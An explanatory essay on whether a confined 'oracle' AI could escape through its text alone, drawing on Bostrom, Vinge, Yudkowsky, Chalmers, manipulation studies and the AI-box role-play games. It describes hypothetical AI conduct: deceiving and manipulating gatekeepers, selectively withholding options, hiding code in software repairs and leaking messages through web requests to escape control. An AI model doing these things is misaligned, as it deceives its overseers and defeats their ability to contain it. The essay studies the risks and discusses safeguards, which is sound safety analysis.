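# Can the words of a confined AI system endanger the people who read them?

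## What is a boxed AI, and what does it mean to call its text hazardous?

A boxed AI, or boxed system, is an artificial intelligence system whose operators have cut it off from the world except for a narrow channel, usually text, to the people who question it. Boxing is meant as a safety measure for systems that may be far more intelligent than their makers, because a program with no network connection, machinery or money can do little damage by itself. The standard objection is that what the program writes can change what its readers do, perhaps so much that they let it out. People disagree about how much this matters, and their arguments draw on philosophy, role-play games and experiments with people who read or chat with AI systems.

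Most of the literature deals with one kind of boxed system, the oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define it as an AI "that does not act in the world except by answering questions". According to the *Oracle AI* page on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this debate took place, the name goes back to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Part of the oracle's appeal is that people with different values could agree on what a safe one would do. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter report on the same problem, points out that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want a different autonomous AI, but would all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

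Boxing, in that report, means restricting the system's means of influencing the world. In the suggested setup, the computer sits in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and controls few or no moving parts. High explosives surround the cage, a person willing to set them off holds the trigger, and everything is inside a concrete bunker. On this view, crude barriers are better because a very clever program might hack an advanced lock but cannot break through a wall without limbs. These measures stop signals and objects, but they don't block the oracle's answers, which are the reason for having it.

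In an invented example, five engineers maintain the software in hospital infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients' veins at a set rate. They keep an oracle on a computer that has no network connection and sits in a locked room. One of them types a question about the code, the answer appears on a screen, which is the text channel, and all five read it and decide what to do. The head of the team can order or refuse a network connection for the computer, so she is the gatekeeper, the person with the power to release a boxed system. All five are overseers, a broader term for anyone whose job is to judge an AI system's output or conduct. If the box holds, the oracle can affect the world only through these five people.

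### Bostrom's information hazards

Writers who call such answers hazardous often borrow the term "information hazard" from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). Bostrom defines it as a risk that comes from spreading "(true) information", or from the chance that it will spread, where the information may do harm or help someone to do it. He leaves out harm from false information because many of the ways it hurts people are obvious. His definition therefore excludes a case where the oracle assures the engineers that a faulty pump is sound and a patient dies, as well as a persuasive falsehood that gets the oracle released. He also excludes commands, such as a dictator's order to invade, because the harm comes from the act of giving the order and not from any fact it conveys.

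Many people have since used the term more loosely, for any text that can cause harm. Others reserve it for information that harms the person who learns it, a usage that a post for the research group Convergence Analysis criticizes as too narrow. The post suggests calling that subset "knowledge hazards". It also stresses the word "risk", because information can be hazardous even if the harm never occurs, though there should be some specific reason to expect it.

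In his paper, Bostrom lists more than two dozen types of hazard without estimating how common or serious each one is. Seven of them are relevant to a boxed AI.

Data hazards and idea hazards concern content that somebody can use. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard. The bare idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction was an idea hazard, because a competent developer could work out the rest. The oracle would produce a data hazard if it printed the exact lines where the pump software fails, and an idea hazard if it only mentioned that an outsider could reach pumps of this design by radio.

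An evocation hazard comes from how information is presented. A vivid description can set off mental processes that the same facts in dry prose would not, so two answers with identical content may affect the engineers differently. A neuropsychological hazard comes from the way human brains happen to work, and a more ideal reasoner would not be vulnerable to it. Bostrom's real-world example is photosensitive epilepsy, in which flickering lights or certain geometric patterns trigger seizures. That is an effect of light on the visual system, which is quite different from harm caused by reading a sentence.

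An ideological hazard is true information that leads to harm when it combines with a reader's false or incomplete beliefs. Bostrom imagines a man, Bob, who will do whatever a certain scripture commands but does not yet know that it commands him to drink sea water. Telling him this truth about the scripture harms him. This type of hazard deserves more attention in the boxed case than its name suggests, because a system that can work out what its readers get wrong may not have to lie to them. Suppose the head of the pump team wrongly believes that the hospital network has no link to the internet. The oracle could prompt a dangerous connection just by observing, correctly, that connecting to the hospital network would speed up repairs.

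A commitment hazard is information that weakens someone's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. In the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver gains by wearing a blindfold, since he can no longer swerve in time and his opponent knows it. Blackmail is similar, because a target who never learns of the threat cannot give in to it.

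Bostrom's last type, the artificial intelligence hazard, covers threats that come mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication and only secondarily from any equipment attached to it. He includes the boxed case, in which a superintelligence that can only exchange text with human gatekeepers "might hack or talk its way out of its confinement" and then get people to do its bidding or take control of robots. He adds that a program would have to be very advanced to pose a significant threat this way.

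Nick Bostrom's "Information Hazards", the best-known paper on dangerous information, discusses a confined AI that talks to people but does not treat its words as a separate class of hazard. The paper uses the term "information system hazard" for cases where some input or interaction makes a non-human information system behave badly. Bostrom leaves AI hazards out of this category, apart from special cases such as a virus that infects an AI's operating system, because the risks of intelligence in general are too varied. Human brains are information systems too, and a category that covered everything brains and robots might do would explain little. He instead classes AI risks as risks of technological development, alongside nuclear weapons and engineered germs, where the hazardous information is the knowledge of how to build the technology.

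### Three dangers under one name

Arguments about boxed systems tend to conflate three dangers. The first is that the text gets the reader to act for the system, as when the head of the team reads an answer and orders the system to be connected to the network. The second is that the text injures the reader, leaving one of the engineers ill, deluded or in despair, whether or not the system gains anything. The third is that the text contains true information that is dangerous for people to have.

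Knowledge of software flaws is a present-day example of dangerous knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that one AI system, working on its own, found 77% of the flaws planted in real software for the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. It also found some flaws that nobody had planted. A defender can use such findings to repair a program, and an attacker can use them to break into it. If the pump team's oracle produces a list like this, the list is hazardous in Bostrom's sense whatever the oracle's aims, and it would be just as hazardous if a trusted colleague had compiled it.

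They matter a great deal when the text is meant to persuade its reader. An answer that argues for a network connection is worrying because of what the system might do with one, while the same words from a hospital technician would be an ordinary request. Bostrom's definition covers this danger, and the danger of harm to the reader, only when the danger comes from true information. The debate about boxed systems is mostly about these two dangers, which are also the main subject here. Dangerous knowledge is a real problem too, but the risk depends largely on who else sees the answer.

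One answer can be dangerous in more than one way. A true list of flaws in the pumps is dangerous knowledge, and it can also help a system persuade people to let it fix them.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by good reasons or bad. Superhuman persuasion is the ability to persuade better than the best human persuaders, though writers disagree about how much better. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) separate persuasion from coercion, which works through something close to an irresistible threat, and from exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. They divide persuasion itself into rational persuasion and manipulation.

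*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. A rational persuader is open about their goals, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny. A manipulator bypasses or wears down the target's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is a form of manipulation.

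These definitions describe the process of influence, not its outcome. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does some harm as a process, because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation. Whether the outcome is also harmful depends on whether the attempt works and whether the change is bad for the person. Honest persuasion can cause harm too. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, good arguments persuade someone to feed a child a nutritious meal, and that person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The head of the pump team might release a dangerous system because it tricked her, or because it gave her reasons that were good as far as she could tell.

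Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each leaves something out. Nagging and guilt trips are done openly, so manipulation doesn't have to be secret. Accurate statements can also manipulate, through selection or framing. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. The philosopher Claudia Mills describes the manipulator as someone who offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, so a reader may not notice that the reasons are bad.

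Suppose the oracle reports that a flaw in the pumps lets an outsider change a patient's dose, that the team will need eleven days to repair it by hand, and that the oracle could install the repair tonight if it had a network connection. All of this is true. Two different oracles could have written this same message. One has given the engineers all the relevant information it has. The other has deliberately left out that switching off the pumps' radio would make them safe for those eleven days, because it is trying to get the connection. The head of the team may find the missing option herself if she is good at her job. But however carefully she reads the message, she can't tell which oracle wrote it, because the text doesn't show whether the oracle withheld anything or why.

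Experiments with present-day chatbots suggest that ordinary readers often miss such motives. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss financial or emotional decisions with an AI agent. Some agents had a hidden instruction to steer the person towards a harmful choice. Between 76% and 87% of people with a manipulative agent still rated it helpful, compared with 87% to 98% of those with a neutral one. However, participants could rate an agent helpful without thinking it honest, and nobody asked them directly about ulterior motives. In the financial scenarios, 13% to 29% of those with a manipulative agent brought up the subject unprompted.

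People looking for manipulation also have trouble agreeing on when it is present. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers independently labelled 100 chatbot replies for manipulative tactics and hidden incentives. Their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was barely above chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. The team gave up on detecting manipulation from the conversation alone and built an interface that showed users the tactics and hidden aims in the chatbot's own plan.

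That worked much better. In a trial, 488 people rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and those who saw the disclosures moved 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden goal than those who did not. (Persuasion experiments mostly report such movements in percentage points, where one point is one step on a scale of 0 to 100.) The protection depended on the chatbot stating its tactic and aim before each reply, in a form the interface could use. The engineers have only the reply, but unlike most of the people in these trials, they know from the start that it may be an attempt to influence them.

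## Why might words alone defeat the box?

The idea of confining a dangerous machine and using only its results is older than the debate about oracles. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He thought that superhuman machines were coming and would be a threat, but argued that people could contain them with rules or physical barriers, examine their output and use it safely. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the classic reply at a NASA symposium seven years later.

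Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asks the reader to imagine being confined at home with a narrow data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that, over a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. In *Technological Singularity*, a shorter version of the essay, Vinge (1993) wrote only of "a way to escape", which might just mean physically breaking out. The longer symposium version is more worrying for anyone who plans to read a boxed system's answers, because the masters asked for the advice and it does help them.

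At this speed ratio, one hour for the masters is a million hours for the prisoner, or about 114 years of thought. The prisoner can do ten years of planning in just over five minutes of outside time. If one of the masters reads a message and types a reply two minutes later, the prisoner has had nearly four years to prepare for it. Vinge guessed that a mind like this would burn out in a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years inside.

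The extra time doesn't bring extra information, though. In that hour the masters might send thirty messages of twenty words each, so the prisoner gets about a page of new material on them in 114 years. The prisoner can rehearse the conversation, but only against a mental picture of the masters, so any errors in that picture carry over into the rehearsal.

Vinge saw another limit in a mind that is merely fast, which he called "weakly superhuman". He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of life. By the same reasoning, a sped-up human mind would have only human ideas about how to persuade people, though it would have far longer to refine them. He thought "strong superhumanity", a different quality of mind, was the better guide to the future. His house example shows little about such a mind, except that it should do at least as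 well as the fast one.

He also objected to Drexler's other safeguard, rules built into the machine. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. The owner of a boxed machine is under similar pressure, because a rival who restricts his machine less will probably get more out of it.

### Yudkowsky's dialogue and Chalmers's sealed world

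In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, presented the dispute as a short dialogue. One speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than people, but that a "transhuman" one, which thinks faster and better than any human, would convince them to let it out. The box's security doesn't matter, this speaker says, because "Humans are not secure." The first speaker can't imagine being persuaded, and the two agree to settle the question with a role-playing game, which Yudkowsky later played with real opponents.

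Yudkowsky's claim is bolder than Vinge's. Vinge's prisoner needs masters who take useful advice without seeing where it leads. Yudkowsky's gatekeeper lets the AI out even though she understands exactly what it is asking her to do and has resolved beforehand to refuse.

The philosopher David Chalmers looked for a box that would give the system as little as possible to work with. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of one of his talks, lists his rules: create the AI in a simulated world, allow no exits from it, feed in nothing from outside, and go slowly. "Singularity" is the usual name for a runaway growth of machine intelligence. People would watch the simulation, but the minds inside it could not see how the watchers reacted, so they could not learn how to manipulate them.

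Chalmers concluded in 2010 that a truly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless. A system that nobody observes is useless, and observing it lets out information that affects the observer. If the system can talk to its makers, it can tell them about the diseases it would cure and the poverty it would end if released. Forbidding conversation would not remove the risk, because a system with access to human writing could model its watchers and behave, inside its simulated world, in whatever way would lead them to let it out. Even without human texts, it might find clues about people in the simulation, since people designed it.

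Chalmers's confidence depended on the kind of system. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than humans and "AI++" for one as far beyond the smartest human as humans are beyond a mouse. He thought an AI++ that wanted to leave would almost certainly do so. With earlier systems, he expected a sealed simulation to allow at least some time for safe observation. He also noted that the operators could slow the simulation's clock. This directly answers Vinge's example, because slowing the prisoner a millionfold would give it only an hour to think for each hour outside. But slowing the system gives up much of its usefulness, and a strongly superhuman mind would still have better ideas than its keepers, though more slowly.

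In *The Singularity*, a later reply to commentators on his article, Chalmers notes that the problem has a forerunner in computer security. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to confine a program so that it can't leak the data it works on. One commentator, Roman Yampolskiy, held that nobody should ever release a boxed AI, even with reason to believe it benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed. He wrote that somebody will probably build an unconfined system in the end, and that it is presumably better if the first one is benign. This is a respectable argument for opening the box, and a boxed system could repeat it word for word. Its gatekeeper would then have to judge whether the system really was benign.

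### The argument in five premises

Put together, these arguments need five premises:

1. The system has aims that its release would serve.
2. It models its readers well.
3. People must read its output for it to be useful.
4. Some text that it could send would move some reader to do what it needs.
5. It can find that text.

If all five premises are true, a box is unsafe whenever someone reads the AI system's output, however secure the box is otherwise. The first premise describes the system's motive, and the other four its means.

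Chalmers took the first as a working assumption and admitted that it might be a kind of anthropomorphism. The usual argument for it is that freedom is useful for almost any purpose. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarking to him around 1990 that a machine trying to play perfect chess might convert the resources of the universe into computers as a step towards that goal. A box would limit how well such a machine could play, which would give it a reason to escape even if it didn't resent its captivity or wish anyone harm.

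*Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, an essay that questions this premise, contrasts machine learning with evolution. An animal that fails to maintain itself doesn't pass on its patterns, so self-preservation is a precondition for everything else in its mind. Machine learning selects parameters, architectures and training procedures by how well they perform a task, and whole systems don't have to struggle to survive. This is a good reason not to expect a built-in drive to escape, but it doesn't rule out a case like Minsky's chess machine, which has no such drive and would seek the computers only to help it play chess. An oracle would be safer in this respect if it treated each question as a separate job and had no goals for what happened after its answer, but its makers would have to know that it really worked that way.

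The second premise depends on what the system has been able to learn. Drexler proposed in 2015 to withhold knowledge about people from it. Developers would reduce an AI to the most compact form that could still learn, then teach copies of it only what particular tasks require, so an AI that excels at designing hypersonic aircraft might know nothing about language or politics. Drexler concedes that if a system has informal knowledge about the world, how much it could infer "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". Today's chatbots, by contrast, learn from enormous collections of human writing, much of it by people trying to persuade each other.

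Making a system intelligent can also conflict with keeping it ignorant. In commentaries on Chalmers's article, Francis Heylighen feared that AI would lack the body on which human intelligence depends, and Chris Nunn feared that it would lack the culture. Chalmers answered that designers can build both in, if necessary by simulating a physical and cultural environment. He may well be right, but an environment rich enough to teach a system about human culture would also teach it a lot about the people outside the box.

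The third premise is the hardest to deny, since it is close to a description of what an oracle is for. But the output people read can take different forms. Drexler would have his specialist systems return mathematical expressions or engineering specifications, which leave less room for rhetoric than free prose. Other limits on output are also possible.

The fourth premise is easy to accept as it stands, because it requires only some text and some reader. People often change their minds after reading something, and the pump engineers consult their oracle so that its answers will affect what they do. The premise is much more doubtful if "some reader" means a particular gatekeeper who has decided to refuse. There may be no sequence of words that would change her mind, even though a vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10^300 different strings of a hundred words.

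The choice of reader also matters because, to be released, the system has to persuade someone who can release it or someone who can influence that person. In the hospital, only the head of the team can order a network connection. But if the oracle convinces one of the other four engineers, the head may hear its argument from a colleague she has trusted for years, without being told that it came from the oracle.

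The fifth premise is the weakest, at least where the reader is wary. Speed alone isn't enough. A mind that checked a billion messages a second for 114 years would get through fewer than 10^19 of those 10^300 strings, so it would need insight into the reader to know where to look. It also could practise only on its own model of her, and one clumsy attempt may put her on guard for good. The proponents mostly offer confident judgements here. Vinge has "little doubt" that the prisoner would succeed, Yudkowsky thinks a transhuman mind could "probably" take over a human one, and Chalmers calls the task straightforward, though only for an AI++. Each infers skill at persuasion from general intelligence, which is plausible, but none of them shows how well that skill would work on a reader who is determined to resist it.

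### Capturing a mind and winning a favour

How strong the fifth premise must be depends on what the words must achieve. Yudkowsky argues that a transhuman AI could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. He calls this a "very strong claim", and says the same of his opponents' claim that they can't imagine how even a real transhuman AI could persuade them once they had made up their minds. There is also an intermediate possibility, that a system might sway some gatekeepers on some days but have no reliable power over anybody. The opponents' claim is also partly a report about their imagination, so they could be sincere and an AI might still be able to persuade them.

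One of the weaker claims is that the system could win small concessions. Yudkowsky's example is a gatekeeper who grants "input-only" access to the internet, meaning that the system may request web pages but can't send anything else. Each request has to name a page, though, and the name can carry a message to whoever runs the website. Suppose the pump team's oracle asks to look up the manufacturer's manuals. The head of the team could agree without feeling that she had released anything. She might be right about her own oracle, but a cleverer one might use its requests to send messages out.

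The other weak claim is Vinge's, that the system could give advice whose effects free it later. Nobody has to give in to the system for this to happen. The five engineers ask for a repair to the pump software, the oracle writes one, and they test it and install it on hundreds of pumps, which have radios. If the engineers missed something in the new code, it is now running on all those machines outside the locked room, even though the head of the team refused every request for a connection.

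Yudkowsky deliberately excluded cases like these from his game. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper decides to let the AI out, so getting the gatekeeper to accept a complicated blueprint for a manufacturing device doesn't count, even if a real AI could obviously use the device to escape. He suggested a variant in which such a "Trojan Horse" gift would count, with a third person judging whether it had happened. The exclusion makes sense for testing the strong claim, but the weaker claims are more pressing for somebody running a real box, because an AI could escape through ordinary trust in a tool that has worked well so far, without any extraordinary power over anybody's mind.

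They also change which premises matter most. If the oracle only needs the engineers to install its software, the fourth premise is close to certain, because they already intend to install it. The fifth depends on whether the oracle can hide something in the code from five competent people, which takes programming skill more than persuasion. The argument then depends mostly on the first premise, because an oracle with no interest in getting out has no reason to hide anything.

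### Why altruism is no defence

In computer security, social engineering means breaking into a system by manipulating its users instead of attacking its machinery. In the standard case, a con artist phones an office and persuades a clerk to reveal a password. Choosing a gatekeeper of good character, who won't sell access for money or power, offers little protection against an AI system that can appeal to the gatekeeper's altruism.

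A very capable system could offer far more, if released, to a gatekeeper who wants to help others than to one who wants something for herself. Nearly all of Chalmers's examples of what an AI might say to its makers are about people its release would help, including those who would otherwise die in the coming days and months.

Suppose the pump oracle reports that the flaw has a one in a hundred chance of harming a patient on any given day, and that the team's own repair will take eleven days. The risk of waiting is then about one in ten. The head of the team can picture that patient. She has no comparable figure for the risk of connecting the oracle, and the better she is at her job, the less comfortable she will be letting a known danger continue because of one she can't measure. The report may even be true. Because she is kind, facts about suffering can move her even though she is no easier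 to fool, and the oracle chooses which of those facts she hears.

A gatekeeper's good character is therefore no substitute for a second opinion, or for a rule that doesn't leave the decision to one person. This doesn't mean callous people make better gatekeepers, since they bring risks of their own.

Even so, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom judge in *Thinking inside the box* that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, though still potentially dangerous. They start from the problem that a superintelligent system could steer the future according to flawed goals, which has proved considerably harder to solve in general than people expected. An oracle restricted to giving answers may have the same flawed goals, but it can't act on them directly as an unrestricted system can. It first has to get a person to do something, and that person may refuse, make a mistake or ask a colleague.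 If the oracle does get out, its owners are in roughly the same position as if they had never confined it.

The box could leave its keepers worse off if they trust it too much. They might build a more dangerous system than they would otherwise dare to, or check the system's answers less carefully. The oracle is the safer choice only if its keepers treat the box as one precaution among several.

### "I can always just say no"

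The first speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue gives the reply that occurs to almost everybody, which is that whatever the AI writes, "I can always just say no." The second speaker answers that the AI would make the gatekeeper want to let it out. The gatekeeper is able to refuse, but she will do so only for as long as she wants to, and the AI is trying to change what she wants. In the same way, a former smoker who starts again was able to refuse the cigarette but no longer wanted to.

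Proponents add that a gatekeeper's confidence is poor evidence that she would keep the system confined. She is confident because none of the arguments she can think of would move her, but a system much more intelligent than she is would presumably be better at finding others that might. Yudkowsky refuses to explain how he played his side of the game, and tells readers to "respect the unknown unknowns".

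Repetition also works against the gatekeeper, because the system gets out if she agrees even once. If each conversation carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of release, a team that consulted the system four times a day would have about a 63% chance of releasing it within 250 working days. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and real conversations aren't independent, since a gatekeeper may grow more suspicious or more tired over time. But one refusal is weak evidence that she would refuse in each of the next thousand conversations.

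Much of the reply still holds. The proponents' answer assumes that the system can change what the reader wants even when she expects it to try. This repeats the fourth and fifth premises, so anyone who doubts them has no reason to find the answer convincing. "It would make you want to" describes success without explaining how the system would achieve it. A winning argument may exist even if nobody can imagine one, but imagining a very intelligent machine doesn't prove that it does.

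The reply is also stronger if it doesn't depend on willpower. A gatekeeper can decide in advance that no argument from the oracle will count as a reason for release, however good it seems, just as a bank clerk may not open the vault for a customer with a moving story. She can also require the agreement of a second person who has never read the oracle's messages. She might have other AI systems examine its answers too. Drexler has argued that collusion among superintelligent systems is fragile under conditions that are natural to set up, and if so, one system could point out what another had left out. A clever enough oracle might still talk her into dropping these arrangements, but it would have to persuade several people, some of whom it never gets to address.

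However, even the strongest refusal covers only requests. The head of the pump team can always refuse the oracle a network connection, but she can't reject all of its answers, because then there would be no point in keeping it. Each time she accepts an answer, she chooses to use something the oracle wrote.

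## What did the AI-box games show?

Yudkowsky's role-playing game tests only whether a person who has resolved not to release a boxed AI will keep refusing. It does not test the danger of using the AI's answers. One player pretends to be a superintelligent AI in a box, the other plays its gatekeeper, and the two talk in a private text chat. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays her a small sum agreed in advance. Afterwards the players reveal only who won.

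The protocol that Yudkowsky published in 2002 requires the gatekeeper to keep talking for at least two hours, but she doesn't have to be reasonable. She may answer with logic, nonsense or a flat no, and she may drop out of character. The AI player may lie and may use arguments that would be unethical outside the game. He may promise her anything within the game, but he can't make real-world threats or offers, such as $100 of his own money. A release counts only if she chooses it knowingly, not if he tricks her into typing the words.

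The AI player decides most of the facts in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, he can say he has provided one, and both players then treat it as real. She can't reply that she tried it and it killed the patients, because he supplies the results of every test. He can also make up how the AI was built. If she asks for a week to think, he can announce that a week has passed. She doesn't have to care about any of this, and can accept the cure and still refuse to let the AI out.

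The rule is sensible because it stops a gatekeeper from winning by demanding something that no human player can supply. But a real AI would have to produce the cure, or at least persuade people that it had. The pump engineers can test their oracle's software before they believe what it tells them about that software. A gatekeeper in the game must accept such claims as true, so her decision shows how she responds to a benefit that is certain within the story.

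### Three releases in five games

Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, in March and July of 2002. The gatekeepers were Nathan Russell, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean, with $20. Both let him out. Persuading McFadzean took about four hours, according to Yudkowsky (2002) in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, an email discussion of the games. The full protocol lets the AI player continue past the two-hour minimum for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to listen, but Yudkowsky wrote it only after these games. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the minimum time, though he reports that he followed the later rules for the AI player anyway.

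People then began to offer him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him. His 2008 essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games on these terms. He checked that the gatekeepers could afford to lose the money. He won the first game and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

That makes three releases in five games, or 60%, but five games are far too few to establish a rate. The record is compatible with release rates from about 15% to about 95% (the exact 95% confidence interval). If gatekeepers like these released the AI only 15% of the time, about one in forty sets of five games would still have three or more releases, and three or fewer would be about equally rare if they released it 95% of the time.

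Even this wide interval is valid only if the games were alike and the gatekeepers were typical of some larger group. Yudkowsky said he would play only against people who actually proposed boxing a superhuman AI and who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. He relaxed this rule for the last three gatekeepers, who seemed to him more curious than convinced. All five volunteered for a long argument with him about AI, so they may not be representative of hospital engineers or security guards.

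Both losses came when a lot of money was at stake, and some readers concluded that Yudkowsky could win only against people with little to lose. The gatekeeper who released him in the third game partly agreed. He later wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods, and he doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious motive outside the game. This explanation is plausible, but the results barely support it. If money made no difference and the three releases were randomly distributed among the five games, both low-stakes games would still end in release 30% of the time.

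On the protocol page, Yudkowsky calls the results of the AI-box games "strictly anecdotal evidence" and leaves readers to decide whether anecdotes are better than nothing.

### The dispute over secrecy

Nobody outside the games can check what happened in them. When somebody asked for the transcripts in July 2002, Yudkowsky replied that keeping them secret was part of the point. He expected readers to say they would never have fallen for that. If they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, he thought, they would find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password" (a root password gives full control of a computer).

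If he meant that as more than a joke, his later record counts against it, because he lost two of the five games and a password should work every time. In the 2008 essay he gave only one hint about his method, saying that there was no "super-clever special trick" and that he had done it the hard way.

Privacy also affects how people play. After a later game, one of the players wrote that the conversation contained many things they wouldn't want online, and that it would have gone differently if they had expected to publish it. A gatekeeper who knows that strangers will read the log has an extra reason to refuse, because she won't want to be known as the person who gave in.

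One objection is that a secret game proves very little. *About the AI Box Experiment*, a critical post on LessWrong, argues that the game shows only that Yudkowsky can persuade somebody to post a message announcing the AI's release. The gatekeeper might have taken a bribe, or agreed to report a loss because she thought the story would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously. Yudkowsky denies bribing anyone, but readers have to take his word for it.

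Yudkowsky had answered a version of this complaint in 2002. The gatekeeper has the final say on whether the AI player broke the rules, and she has to announce the release herself. So if the AI player cheats with her consent, he argued, getting that consent "shows something in itself". It does show that she can be persuaded to go along with cheating, but the game is meant to test whether she would release a dangerous AI. Many people would tell a white lie for a cause they believed in and still refuse to release a machine they thought might kill them.

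Hal Finney, a cryptographer, was impressed by the games but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been. In the email discussion, Finney (2002) asked what they had imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. He suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game and give her reasons not to release the AI. This would have shown how firm she was at the start while keeping the game's conversation secret. Yudkowsky called it a very interesting point and promised to suggest it next time.

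Another compromise is to let one trusted person read the log and report whether the players kept to the rules. Tuxedage, a pseudonymous LessWrong user who played several games in 2013, did this for a win and a loss. A reader confirmed that the log of the win followed the rules, and a former opponent did the same for the loss. Such a check largely rules out invented games and bribery in the chat, but the players could still have made a private arrangement elsewhere.

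At least one winning AI player has published a log, in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015). The most popular comment came close to what Yudkowsky had predicted. The commenter wrote that he would never have done what the gatekeeper did if he had been worried about an unfriendly AI, but he also found the log very convincing evidence that somebody would let a boxed AI out. Publishing the log therefore seems to have persuaded at least one doubter about people in general, though not about himself, which is a better result than the case for secrecy would suggest.

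### Later games

Other people's results are mixed too. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reports losing a first game as the AI early in 2013 and then winning one. The winning game had stricter rules for the gatekeeper, who had to read and consider each message and could not look at other websites. Tuxedage also won a game as the gatekeeper.

Tuxedage played the AI in two more games that year and lost both, according to *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. Both were for a fee of $300, which would have risen to $750 in all if Tuxedage had won. The first game lasted two and a half hours and the second five. In the first, the players had changed the rules so that the gatekeeper decided the facts of the story, which removed one of the AI player's main advantages.

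Before the games, Tuxedage expected to win with 90% probability in one and 85% in the other, while the gatekeepers put Tuxedage's chance at 2% and below 1%. The gatekeepers won both games but came away less sure of themselves. Each reported coming close to losing, and they guessed that Tuxedage would beat an average person 80% or 90% of the time. After the last game, Tuxedage wrote, "I'm not sure what this proves," and the gatekeepers' guesses deserve some caution because Tuxedage had by then won one of four games as the AI.

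Justin Corwin played the AI far more often than either of them. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, he ran 26 games with no time limit, and many but not all of his gatekeepers let him out. He approached his gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's had approached Yudkowsky. This avoids relying on people who were eager for the challenge, but it lets the AI player choose his opponents. Having no time limit also let him keep going for as long as they were willing to continue.

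In a more recent game, a software engineer who had thought it impossible to lose gave in after about four hours. Datawitch reports in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* that no money was involved and that the two players lived together, so the AI player knew the gatekeeper well. Several readers were unimpressed. One offered to play gatekeeper and bet at least $10,000 of his own money against $1,000, and predicted that nobody would accept.

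Another of those readers had once won as gatekeeper without reporting it, and wondered how many others had done the same. A gatekeeper who gives in has a better story to tell than one who says no for two hours. If people report losses by the gatekeeper more readily than wins, the AI player succeeds less often than the published games suggest. AI players sometimes write up their defeats, as in *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, but there is no register of games from which to work out a total.

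The scoring can also hide successes by the AI player. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss after two hours and twenty minutes. By the end, the AI had access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones, and the gatekeeper had allowed it to release nanobots, microscopic robots, into the atmosphere. None of this counted as a win because the gatekeeper had never agreed to let the AI out, though someone confining a real AI would presumably consider it a disaster.

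In all of these games, a person played the AI. No careful study seems to have tested a language model in that role against human gatekeepers, though one would now be cheap to run. *I Want to Break Free!* (2024) studies persuasion between language models in a social hierarchy, with no human gatekeeper. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which models were more persuasive than paid human persuaders, but the participants were not acting as gatekeepers.

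### Only human, but only playing

People who take the games seriously argue that if a human playing the AI can sometimes win, a much more capable system should do better. The human player is no more intelligent than the gatekeeper, has a few hours, and wins only if she openly decides to release him. Datawitch points out that a real superintelligence could have read years of the gatekeeper's private messages and could argue with her for eight hours every day.

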